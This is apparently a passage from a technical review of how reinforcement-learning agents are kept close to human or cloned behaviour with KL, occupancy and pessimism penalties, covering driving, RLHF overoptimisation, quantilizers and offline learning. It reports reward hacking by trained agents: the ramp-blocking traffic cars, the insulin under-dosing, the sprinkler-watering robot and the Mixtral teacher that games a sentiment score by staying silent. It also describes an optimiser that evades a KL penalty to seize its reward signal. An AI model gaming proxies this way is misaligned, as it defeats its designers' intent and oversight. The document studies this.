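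Racing has similar problems with etiquette. Drivers may fight hard for position but must not push each other off the track, and stewards often have to judge who was to blame. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony agent for the racing game Gran Turismo. Its designers approximated this etiquette in the reward by penalizing collisions, with separate penalties for hitting a car from behind and for unsporting contact. A team of Sophy agents lost to four of the best human players in July 2021 and beat them that October.

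*SHRED* (2026) continues this approach by giving cars, pedestrians and cyclists separate rewards and training them together without demonstrations. Unlike recordings, written rewards let a designer ask for behaviour that people rarely show, such as a full stop at every stop sign. But the designer has to think of each norm and define it precisely, whereas recordings also include habits nobody thought to write down.

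### Adding a reward to imitation

Many driving projects start with a large collection of demonstrations, then use rewards to correct the cloned policy. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo report in *ChauffeurNet* that cloning could not handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. They added artificially disturbed versions of the human driving, some of which ended in collisions or off the road, and penalized the network for those outcomes. The resulting policy could drive a real car.

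Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, went further by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and maximized

expected reward + λ × average log-probability of the recorded actions

The reward covers only safety, falling when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or too close to the edge of the road. The second term keeps the car close to human driving only in the situations that people recorded. Elsewhere, the reward dominates. The KL penalty that Cornelisse and colleagues use applies in every situation the car encounters.

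The table gives failure rates by human replay for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure is a collision or leaving the road. "Imitation with practice" trains a policy to match the recordings while it drives in the simulator. Progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver's.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
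| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the agent trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning failed 38% less often than the best imitation method. Across all scenes, it failed slightly more often and made less progress. A car that drives less distance has fewer chances to crash, but the agent trained by reinforcement learning alone made the least progress and still failed most often overall.

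Lu and colleagues then sorted a sample of 80 failures, 40 from each of two methods, by what had gone wrong. Imitation and practice had 16 side-scrapes and eight departures from the road, while the combined method had eight and two. But seven of the combined method's failures came from moving into the wrong lane or merging badly, compared with none for imitation and practice. The reward had no term for lanes, so the car learned to respect them only through the imitation term, and that may not have been enough. In another 15 of the combined method's failures, the car left the recorded path and a replayed vehicle hit it, compared with six for imitation and practice.

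Imitation struggles with dangerous situations partly because it measures a plan's distance from the human path regardless of whether the difference is dangerous. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking. If a person stops two metres behind an obstacle, a plan that stops three metres short of the human position and one that goes three metres past it have the same squared error, but only the second hits the obstacle. *DriveDPO* therefore trains the policy on pairs of plans, so that it learns to prefer a safe, human-like plan to an unsafe one that looks very similar to what the person did.

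They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a plan from 0 to 100 by multiplying three quantities:

no at-fault collision × staying on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Here "time to collision" measures whether the car keeps a safe margin. The policy scored 90.0, compared with 88.1 for the best imitation-based method and 94.8 for human drivers. Since Shang and colleagues also used this score to decide which plans were safe during training, some of the improvement may come from the policy learning the scoring rules.

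Training a clone to raise such a score can make it drive worse, depending on how the score is weighted. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the NAVSIM score as a reward to improve a policy that had learned by imitation. Progress was the easiest part of the score to raise, so the policy first learned to drive more aggressively. It collided and left the road more often, and its total score fell below where it had started. When they instead rewarded only safety and ending up near the human driver's position, the policy stayed safe but progressed slowly.

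Their solution is to train for progress first and then for safety. The table compares this with the planner's original training, which put safety first.

| Driver | Progress | No at-fault collision | Staying on the road | Time to collision | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.8 |
| Safety first | 83.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 90.2 |
| Progress first | 88.9 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 91.8 |

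The total rose even though all three safety measures fell slightly, and the policy now made more progress than the human drivers. With a second planner, the same schedule improved safety and slightly reduced progress, so it does not always make the car more aggressive. Both stages include a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, but the second stage replaces the original clone with the policy produced by the first. The penalty then keeps the car close to behaviour that already favours progress, and only the reward for ending up where the human did still encourages human-like driving.

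## Does a penalty for leaving human behaviour hold under strong optimisation?

A KL penalty discourages unusual behaviour but doesn't forbid it. The anchored Diplomacy agents and drivers mostly had rewards that their designers could trust, such as winning the game or arriving without a crash. The problem is harder when the reward has mistakes in it and the agent is good at finding them. Whether the penalty holds then depends on how large it is compared with the extra reward the agent can get by exploiting a mistake.

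### The price of an unlikely plan

Suppose the anchor would carry out a certain plan, from the first action to the last, with probability p. If an agent follows that plan every time, the divergence over the whole episode, KL(policy ‖ anchor), is ln(1/p). This is 13.8 *nats* (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural) for a one-in-a-million plan and 20.7 nats for a one-in-a-billion plan, so making a plan a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats.

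As with the Diplomacy agents, the best policy gives each plan a probability proportional to the anchor's probability for that plan times exp(reward/λ), where λ is the penalty's weight. Suppose the anchor gives one plan a probability of one in a million, and that plan earns more than all the others, which earn the same as each other.

| Extra reward from the plan | How often the best policy follows it |
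| --- | --- |
| 5λ | 0.015% |
| 10λ | 2.2% |
| 13.8λ | 50% |
| 20λ | 99.8% |

The agent also incurs this penalty only once, while the reward may keep coming. If λ is 0.1, the penalty for the plan is 0.1 × 13.8, or 1.38, units of reward. If the plan earns an extra 0.01 at every step, the gain outweighs the penalty after about 140 steps and keeps growing in longer episodes. Engineers who watch only the average divergence per step could miss such a plan, because 13.8 nats spread over 10,000 steps is 0.0014 per step.

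In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula as a way of updating beliefs. The anchor is the prior, and exp(reward/λ) is the evidence. In the last row of the table, the prior odds are a million to one against the plan, but the evidence favours it by 485 million to one. This interpretation explains why penalised language models still produce varied text, whereas a model trained only to maximise reward would produce only its highest-scoring text, even if the reward were perfect. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for agents whose inner workings are inaccessible. But an error in the reward also counts as evidence, and a large enough error will outweigh any prior that gives the plan a nonzero probability.

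### Rewards that are nearly right

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a KL penalty for diverging from its earlier version. That earlier version learned by predicting human text, so it is a clone in the sense used for the driving agents.

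*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too strongly against a reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, the study used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell while its proxy score kept rising, a pattern called *over-optimisation*.

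One method they tested was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy likes most. The gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Best-of-n has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 60,000 answers uses only about 10 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

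In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, the KL penalty increased the proxy reward at a given distance but not the gold score, so it had about the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise concludes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL. Methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model also suffer from overoptimisation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well.

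How far it is worth going depends on how much people have told the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the gain in true reward grows roughly with

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports twice the budget and about 1.4 times the gain. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the square root of ln M fitted the best achievable scores closely, though for the smallest proxy ln M itself did about as well. These tests selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and did not train a new policy.

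A budget of ln M nats is also exactly enough for the policy to always give an answer that the anchor gives once in M attempts. The theory assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve and predicts only the average gain, so it offers little reassurance about rare, disastrous answers.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent pursuing a fixed objective based on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An incompetent agent is safe in this model, much as an untrained robot just falls over. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. However, the agent in the model is not anchored to human behaviour, so the theorem leaves open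 whether a KL penalty is the right sort of limit.

### Rare but enormous errors

An agent can earn a huge reward while diverging only slightly from the anchor if it exploits an error only occasionally. Suppose the anchor takes some action with probability q, and the agent raises this to α, which is much larger than q but still small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the resulting divergence as approximately α × ln(α/q).

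The danger depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The table shows two ways for the agent to gain an average of 10 units of false reward. The third column assumes that an error of size t or more has probability 1/t² under the anchor, and the fourth assumes a probability of e⁻ᵗ.

| Size of the error | How often the agent exploits it | Cost if errors follow 1/t² | Cost if errors follow e⁻ᵗ |
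| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.09 nats | about 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in 100,000 | 0.0002 nats | about 10 nats |

The third column shows a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average proxy reward with a penalty as close to zero as you like. Such a policy behaves like the anchor almost all the time, so it may be no more useful than the anchor. Its danger depends on what it does in the rare cases when it behaves differently.

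If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, a KL penalty works, and the best penalised policy becomes more useful as the penalty is relaxed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would fool one of the models. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They still expect that real errors are not independent of the true reward and that future rewards may be heavy-tailed. A bounded reward, such as the driving agents' sparse reward, which runs from −1 to +1, removes the danger from heavy tails because it cannot contain extremely large errors.

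### Quantilizers

Another way to deal with rare plans is to cap how much more likely any plan can become. The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the anchor's possible plans by reward and draws one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the anchor's probabilities. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the anchor, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the anchor's, even if the reward is badly wrong.

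A quantilizer with q = 1% follows a plan that has a one-in-a-million chance under the anchor at most once in 10,000 times. Its divergence from the anchor is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. An agent limited only to the same total divergence could follow that plan 38% of the time.

The guarantee is only useful if a hundred times the anchor's expected harm is tolerable. It also has to apply to whole plans, because an agent that chooses separately at each of 20 steps from the top half of the anchor's actions can make a plan 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as it is under the anchor. The cap also doesn't make a bad reward useful. Kwa and colleagues analysed a similar procedure that keeps only plans whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors in the reward are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings the true value back to the anchor's average.

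### The gap between the clone and the person

So far the anchor has represented human behaviour, but in practice it is a clone of that behaviour. The clone's mistakes matter because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose a driver never runs red lights, a clone of that driver runs them with a probability of 0.1%, and the agent always runs them.

| First policy | Second policy | KL divergence |
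| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Clone | 0.001 |
| Agent | Clone | 6.9 |
| Agent | Human | infinite |

Behaviour cloning keeps the human's KL divergence from the clone small. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves, for a version of cloning, that this divergence shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The KL penalty limits the agent's divergence from the clone, but safety depends on the agent's divergence from the human. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that this last divergence can be infinite however small the other two are. For example, if the clone runs one red light in a thousand and the human never runs any, an agent identical to the clone has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from the human.

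A penalty that puts the anchor first, as the driving agents' does, is good at stopping an agent from dropping human habits but much weaker at stopping it from adding inhuman ones. Suppose an agent copies the anchor half the time and takes one bizarre action the other half. Its penalty is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whether the anchor gives that action a probability of one in a million or one in a trillion. With the policy first, the penalty would be 6.2 nats in the first case and 13.1 in the second.

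### What an imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues argue that a strong optimiser could get around the penalty even if the clone of human behaviour were ideal. Their ideal clone assigns a weight to every computable rule that people might be following, favours rules with shorter programs, and updates the weights with each demonstration.

1. Demonstrations don't settle what people would do in a situation that has never come up. A careful imitator therefore leaves some probability on actions that people would never take.
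2. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can steer into such a situation, or wait for one, and then choose whichever of those actions earns the most.
3. Behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward has a short description, since a program can simply search for it.
4. The imitator favours simple rules, so it is especially reluctant to rule this behaviour out.

The proof compares any rule that fits the demonstrations with a rival that is identical until some new event, such as the first hailstorm, and then pursues the reward. The demonstrations contain no hailstorm, so both rules fit them equally well. If the rival's program is 20 bits longer, its weight is smaller by a factor of about 2²⁰, or a million. Once the hail starts, the agent can switch to pursuing the reward with a penalty of no more than about 13.9 nats.

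Cohen and colleagues' theorem sets an upper limit on the penalty for getting near-maximal reward after any unprecedented event. The limit depends on the length of the program needed to describe the reward, the event and the level of reward sought, not on how safely the demonstrators behaved or how long the episode lasts. More demonstrations help only by making simple events no longer unprecedented, and they prove that this raises the limit extremely slowly.

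The extra program would probably be much longer than 20 bits. At 1,000 bits, the ceiling would be 693 nats, far above the budgets in the language-model experiments. But for an agent that takes a million actions, that ceiling averages less than 0.001 nats per action. The argument also assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal.

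Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse than limiting KL. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the anchor is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

### A teacher that says nothing

No one can build the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. Another network scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. The penalty applied when the teacher departed from Mixtral's own behaviour.

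A fixed penalty per *token* (the word or word fragment a language model adds at each step) was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning anything. The researchers therefore gave the agent a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token episode.

The agents learned to send empty messages, because the student usually answers a silent teacher with an empty reply, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5. They used most of their budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing used very little more. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode.

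A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to always do something that Mixtral does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations goes the way the agent's did, so the agent's behaviour was probably further from people's than from the clone's. They did not measure how often such conversations occur in the training data. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts and preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

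When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty messages were about as frequent for the 10-nat agent and more frequent for the 20-nat agent. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push a clone into simple, inhuman behaviour while incurring only a small penalty. It doesn't test the third step of the argument, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward.

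### Asking for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring to an imitator that signals when it is uncertain. Cohen developed this imitator earlier with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of credible rules and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it.

Suppose three rules for how the human acts remain credible at a flooded junction. They assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0 to going, and 0.9, 0.95 and 1 to waiting. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, 0 for going and 0.9 for waiting, and uses the remaining 0.1 to ask a person. As long as the true human rule is in the set, no action gets a higher probability than the human would give it. A KL penalty towards this imitator is therefore at least as strict as one towards the human, which closes the gap in the red-light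 example.

The requests become rarer over time, because the cubes of their probabilities add up to a finite total. For example, the probability could be 1/√t at step t, which means about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. But the method is intractable, and nobody has a practical approximation that keeps the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues also accept that it would limit an agent whose best ideas are ones no person would have.

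### Penalising situations instead of actions

An agent can stay close to its anchor in every action and still end up in very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a controller that doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its proxy reward puts the cost of insulin first, so it learns to give slightly less each time. The doses look normal, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper proposes penalising differences in the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there.

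A proxy reward is *correlated* if it tends to rise and fall with the true reward in the situations that a base policy visits. The base policy serves as the anchor. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as cars drive normally. Cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left the cars on the ramps stuck.

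If r is the correlation, and gains are in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures the difference between the two occupancy measures. It penalises rare outcomes much more heavily than KL does. For a single choice with a one-in-a-million probability, KL is 13.8, while χ² is about a million and its square root about 1,000. With r = 0.8, the formula would then guarantee a true improvement only if the proxy gain exceeded 600 standard deviations. The formula doesn't apply if the agent reaches situations that the base policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a comparable guarantee.

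The experiments used the traffic and insulin simulators, a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, and a small grid world where a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made all its tomatoes look watered. The table shows each method's true reward at its best penalty weight, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
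| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The ordinary penalty on actions prevented the collapse in all four environments. In the pandemic and insulin simulators, though, the agent trained with it performed only about as well as the base policy, while the occupancy penalties allowed real gains. In a fifth test, on language models that give a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, and χ² scored slightly higher than KL (16.94 against 16.81). Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty weights using the true reward, which designers normally can't do.

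Occupancy is also harder to measure than actions, because it requires an extra network that learns to distinguish the situations the agent visits from those the base policy visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original method trained this network too little, so some agents still visited situations that the base policy never reached. Training the network longer substantially reduced those visits.

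Liu and colleagues then trained the agent to do well under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their agents had better worst-case scores than the original method, as expected, since they were trained on that quantity. But the scores exclude runs that reach situations the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be anything. The network detected no such situations in the pandemic and insulin simulators, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed them.

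## What does offline reinforcement learning show about staying close to the data?

An agent that learns offline never acts during training, so it cannot search a simulator for mistakes in its reward. For the same reason, it cannot discover its own mistakes. Unless its designers keep it close to the recorded behaviour, it tends to settle on an action that nobody in the recordings tried.

### The action nobody tried

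Most offline learners train a network to estimate the *value* of each action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. For every recorded step, training moves the estimate towards

reward + discount × highest estimated value in the next situation

Recorded outcomes keep the network's estimates roughly right for actions in the data, but the network has to extrapolate for actions that are missing. Because the formula uses the highest estimate, training selects actions whose value the network overestimates.

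Suppose a car has to steer around a parked van, and the dataset holds 100 recordings of drivers doing so.

| Steering | Times recorded | True value | Estimated value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 degrees | 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 degrees | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 30 degrees | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |

A learner that acts on these estimates steers 30 degrees and hits a wall. In a simulator, it would crash a few times and lower the estimate, but an offline learner can't try the action during training, so the estimate stays too high. The error also affects earlier decisions. With a discount of 0.99, driving towards the van appears to be worth 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.89, when it is really worth 0.59. The learner would choose this street over another worth 0.7.

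This can happen even if the network is right on average. If 100 unseen actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest overestimate will be about 0.25.

### Keeping the estimates in check

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) divide the usual fixes into two types. One keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data, and the other makes the value estimates pessimistic.

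*TD3+BC* belongs to the first family. It adds behaviour cloning to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called TD3, so that the policy maximizes

estimated value − k × squared distance from the recorded action

In the example, the average squared distance from the recorded steering is 5 for the 5-degree turn, 20 for the 10-degree turn and 580 for the 30-degree turn. With k = 0.001, the three turns score 0.495, 0.58 and 0.32, so the car makes the 10-degree turn, which is the best of the three. If k were ten times smaller, the car would choose the 30-degree turn and hit the wall, while a k ten times larger would make it copy the majority and steer 5 degrees.

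*Conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, belongs to the second family. ("Q" is the usual symbol for the value of an action.) It adds a penalty to the training loss:

ln Σ exp(estimated value of each action) − estimated value of the recorded action

Training to minimize this penalty lowers the estimates of actions that look good but are rare in the data, and raises the estimates of common ones. At the start, the downward push is about 0.41 on the 30-degree turn and 0.11 on the 10-degree turn, and the upward push on the 5-degree turn is 0.52. Recorded rewards keep the estimates for the 5-degree and 10-degree turns near their true values. The 30-degree turn has no recorded rewards to counter the penalty, so its estimate keeps falling. But too strong a penalty can also lower the estimate for the 10-degree turn too far, even though that turn is better than the more common 5-degree turn.

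*Implicit Q-learning*, or IQL, never needs an estimate for an unseen action. It replaces the highest estimate in the formula with an average over the recorded actions that leans towards the better ones. If it gives underestimates nine times the weight of overestimates, the average in the example is 0.57, compared with an ordinary average of 0.52. IQL then clones the recorded actions, giving each a weight of

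exp(β × (value of the action − the leaning average))

With β = 3, the car makes the 10-degree turn 25% of the time, up from 20% in the data. With β = 30, it makes that turn 83% of the time. The data has no examples of the 30-degree turn for it to copy. The Diplomacy agents' search used the same kind of formula.

### When rewards improve on imitation

Kumar and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is perfect and the agent starts from the same situations, no offline method can improve on cloning's worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. Rewards can help when these conditions don't hold, or when only a few moments in a task are critical. For example, a robot arm can approach an object in many ways but must grip it precisely, and rewards can teach it which differences from the demonstrator are harmless. This advantage disappears when every step is critical, as in walking along a cliff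 edge.

Data that includes mistakes can also help, provided that it covers the situations a good policy would reach. Kumar and colleagues bound the shortfall in reward under this condition, assuming that the total reward doesn't grow with the length of the task. Their bound grows with the square root of the length for offline reinforcement learning, but in direct proportion to the length for cloning. If a task becomes 100 times as long, the bound becomes 10 times as large for offline reinforcement learning and 100 times as large for cloning.

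The comparison used the same demonstrations for CQL and behavioral cloning. Programs demonstrated the first three tasks in the table, and people demonstrated the rest using a simulated hand.

| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% |
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% |
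| Hammer (human data) | 71.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Door (human data) | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| Pen (human data) | 73.0% | 64.0% | 74.1% |
| Relocate (human data) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tuning used no new trials, so a designer with only the recordings could also do it. Tuning made CQL clearly better than cloning on the scripted tasks, but the differences on human data are within the margins of error. CQL gained much more from data that included failed attempts. With this data, it succeeded 86–92% of the time on the three scripted tasks, while cloning succeeded 15–33% of the time with an equal amount of expert data.

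StarCraft II provides a much larger test on human data. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained agents on about 1.4 million games between people in roughly the top 22% of players. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so even this dataset leaves nearly all of them untried. The ratings in the table are relative to the game's "very hard" computer opponent, which is set at 1,000.

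| Agent | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| Cloning | 1,380 |
| Cloning, then further cloning of top players' wins | 1,485 |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 |
| Cloned policy with search during play | 1,578 |
| AlphaStar, with online training | 2,968 |

The "actor-critic" agent starts as a clone and shifts towards actions that led to better results than expected. The search agent looks ahead during games, using value estimates learned from human play. Cloning the best players' wins would achieve just over half of the search agent's 198-point lead over plain cloning. The gap to AlphaStar is far larger, but AlphaStar used several orders of magnitude more computing power and a separate network for each of the game's three sides.

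Agents that moved further from human play did badly. A standard form of Q-learning lost every game against the "very hard" opponent. The actor-critic's win rate rose and then fell when its value estimates changed along with its policy, but stayed high when the estimates were fixed to human play. When Mathieu and colleagues used search in training as well as in games, the policy narrowed to a few actions whose value was overestimated. The successful methods all improved on human play in a single round. Kumar and colleagues found that repeated rounds worked better in Atari games, which have at most 18 actions, so the number of untried actions may explain the difference.

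### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also make an agent behave well when its reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots on recordings in which they had replaced every reward with zero, a random number or the negative of the true reward. The recordings came from trained programs, not people. The table gives results for the ATAC algorithm, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance.

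| Robot and dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium skill | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium skill | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, varied skill | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

The hopper is a one-legged robot that earns reward for staying upright and moving forward. In the medium-skill recordings, it stayed up for 457 steps on average. When trained with the reward set to zero, it stayed up for nearly the full 1,000 steps, compared with 808 when trained with the true reward.

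Recording stopped whenever the hopper fell, and Li and colleagues removed the falls from the datasets with wrong rewards. A fall therefore took the hopper outside the data, which a pessimistic learner treats as very bad. If the wrong reward is −1 for every step the hopper stays upright and the discount is 0.99, standing forever is worth −100. ATAC's estimates can go as low as −200, so it can rate leaving the data as even worse. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a *survival instinct*.

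Pessimistic offline learning differs from copying because it takes into account what happens after each action. A policy that copies the recordings will lean too far forward as often as the recorded robot did, while a pessimistic learner avoids leaning that far if the recordings end soon afterward. Like the occupancy penalties in the insulin simulator, pessimism can keep the agent to familiar situations as well as familiar actions.

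The effect depends on the data. Every cheetah recording ran for 1,000 steps however badly the robot moved, so staying within the data didn't favour good movement. The varied hopper data contained many ways to stay upright, and the agent needed the true reward to choose well among them. The algorithm also matters, since CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on most of the walker datasets. Li and colleagues chose each agent's settings by its score on the true task, which a designer who had only the wrong reward couldn't do.

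They then tried to use the survival instinct to make agents safer by deleting every unsafe step from 16 datasets and training ordinary offline agents on the rest. One of these agents, ATAC, kept within the safety limit in 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised method on each task. But in the four tasks that involved driving in circles, it exceeded the limit by a factor of about three to six. Removing unsafe examples does not guarantee safe behaviour if the learner can't find a safe policy in the remaining data.

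The same bias can prevent designers from correcting behaviour they don't want. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the rewards won't easily remove a social bias from the data. For example, suppose a dataset contains 10,000 passes through a stop sign, and drivers stop fully in 50 of them, in line with Tesla's estimate. Some pessimistic methods subtract a penalty proportional to 1/√n for an action recorded n times. If the constant is 1, the penalty is 0.14 for stopping and 0.01 for rolling through. A designer who adds a reward of 0.1 for stopping will still get a car that rolls through. If the dataset had only 200 passes, with one full stop, the reward would have to exceed 0.93.

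### Learning from its own attempts

Recordings of the agent's own behaviour can fill some of the gaps in the demonstrations. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated city where an agent follows pavements and crossings to a destination. The simulation keeps running while the agent decides, so a pedestrian may have moved into a clear path by the time the agent acts. The demonstrator was a planning program with access to the simulator's hidden information, such as each pedestrian's speed.

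Xu and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on 105 demonstrations, once by cloning and once by offline reinforcement learning that combined IQL with CQL's penalty. They let the second agent act in the training cities for another 120 episodes, then trained a new agent on both the demonstrations and these episodes, including the failures. All the agents had a three-second delay before each action. The researchers tested them twice on each of 16 routes in new cities.

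| Training | Reached destination | Collisions per 100 m | Vehicle collisions per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.0% | 17.8 | 0.31 |
| Cloning, always the most probable action | 34.4% | 13.3 | 0.25 |
| Cloning, actions drawn at random | 87.5% | 6.7 | 0.12 |
| Offline learning, demonstrations only | 78.1% | 3.7 | 0.22 |
| Offline learning, with its own runs added | 87.5% | 2.0 | 0.12 |

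With demonstrations alone, offline learning nearly halved the collision rate, but the agent reached the destination less often than the better clone. The figures imply 25 successes and 7 vehicle collisions in 32 runs. Hitting a vehicle ends the run, so those collisions would account for every failure. The agent got better at avoiding collisions in general, but not the most serious kind. However, it succeeded in only three fewer runs than the clone, which could easily be chance.

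With its own runs added to the training data, the agent succeeded as often as the clone and had 3.4 times fewer collisions per 100 metres. But it also had about twice as much data as the clone, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra runs helped because they included situations the demonstrator rarely got into, which is also the idea behind DAgger.

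The clone also sometimes got stuck when it always took its most probable action, a method meant to remove a demonstrator's occasional mistakes. At crossings with signals, it gave waiting a slightly higher probability than moving, so it could wait forever. Sampling actions according to their probabilities let it continue.

### When the agent starts to act

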